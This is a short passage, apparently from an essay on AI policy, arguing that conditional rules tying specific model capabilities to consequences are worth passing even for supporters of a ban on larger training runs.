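The objection is a good reason not to present modest rules as a substitute for the larger decision, but a weak reason to vote against them. Blocking them would help a ban only if politicians then chose the ban instead, and Congress has so far passed neither. Conditional rules also make the disagreement harder to hide, because legislators must write down which capability worries them and what happens when a model has it. A supporter of a ban could propose halting all larger training runs as the consequence,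 and a sceptic would have to accept that or explain what evidence would be enough.
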